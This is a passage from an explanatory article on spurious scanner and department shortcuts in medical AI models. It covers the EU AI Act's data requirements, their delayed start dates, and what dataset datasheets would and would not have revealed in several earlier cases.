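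Keeping the two parts separate helps when the hospital replaces its machines. If each department keeps its usual patients, accuracy stays at 93.0%, because the records still identify the department even though the images no longer do. If the hospital instead starts sending patients to departments at random, engineers can set the second part to zero and get 84.1% accuracy. If they don't, accuracy falls to 72.1%, the same as with the broken shortcut.

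The strongest argument for removal is that a doctor may already know where the patient came from. Suppose a patient on machine +1 has *x* = 0.5 and a true disease probability of 96%. If the model has already used the machine and the doctor then adjusts for the department, the adjustment counts the same evidence twice and raises the estimate to 99.5%. With an image-only score, the same adjustment would have given the correct 96%. Using the machine also makes predictions less accurate for patients who go to the "wrong" one, even though it raises average accuracy, as the worked example showed.

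A sensible rule is to remove these associations from the image model and add information about the department only as a visible input that staff can check and switch off. Rahman and colleagues used the serial number as a visible input, following guidance for the study that supplied their data. They note that including it does not prove that scanner effects are gone from the brain measurements.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

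European law will require some of this examination. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data that companies use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. It applies to the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Most of its requirements have qualifying words:

| What the provider must do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|
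| Manage the data, including how they were collected and where they came from | In ways "appropriate for the intended purpose" |
| State assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent | None of its own |
| Examine the data for possible biases | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination |
| Detect, prevent and reduce the biases found | By "appropriate measures" |
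| Identify gaps in the data and ways to address them | Gaps that are relevant and prevent compliance |
| Use representative data | "Sufficiently representative" |
| Use complete data without errors | "To the best extent possible" |
| Allow for the place and setting in which people will use the system | "To the extent required by the intended purpose" |

The article does not mention scanners or software versions. A shortcut that makes a model miss cancers after a detector is replaced would plausibly count as a bias likely to affect health, and a hospital's equipment is plausibly part of the setting. But a provider could argue that data from three vendors are "sufficiently representative", and the article does not expressly require the provider to count the labels for each instrument. How strict the rule is in practice will depend on technical standards and on the authorities that enforce it.

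The qualifying words are also reasonable given the limits above, because no one could obey a law that required complete data from every combination of instruments.

Article 10 covers the data used in development, so it does not by itself cover data from a scanner that a hospital buys later. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data.

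These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

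### What a datasheet could have caught

The Act also requires technical documentation, which should include datasheets on the training data where relevant. Datasheets come from electronics, where manufacturers use them to describe each component's operating conditions and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Their questions cover why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and processed it, how others should use it, and who maintains it. Several apply directly to instruments, including which hardware or software collected the data, how the collectors validated it, over what period they collected it, and whether they kept the raw data.

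With hindsight, we can ask what honest answers would have revealed in four of the cases described earlier:

| Case | What a datasheet could have revealed | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | The sources and dates of each collection | The perfect match between source and diagnosis, which arose when researchers combined the collections |
| Pneumonia X-rays at Mount Sinai | Two makes of machine in use | The inverted colours and text, which researchers found by looking at the images |
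| Gas recordings in the wind tunnel | The dates on which each gas was recorded | The effect of sensor drift on the readings |
| Mammograms in Aberdeen | The machine models used to calibrate Mia | The software update, which came later on most of the machines |

A datasheet would have been most useful for the gas recordings, because a list of dates for each gas would have shown that the gases were recorded in blocks before other researchers used the data. It would have been least useful for the COVID-19 X-rays, because the problem came from combining two collections. Even if each collection had a perfect datasheet, the people who combined them would still have needed to write one for the combined dataset.

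A datasheet can also list the instruments and labels accurately without showing how they are related. Suppose one dataset has 250 sick and 250 healthy patients on each of two machines, and another has all 500 sick patients on machine A and all 500 healthy ones on machine B. Both datasheets would list 500 patients per machine and 500 per label. To tell the first dataset, which is usable, from the second, which no analysis can repair, a reader needs a table of how many patients with each label were scanned on each machine. The standard datasheet questions do not specifically cover this.
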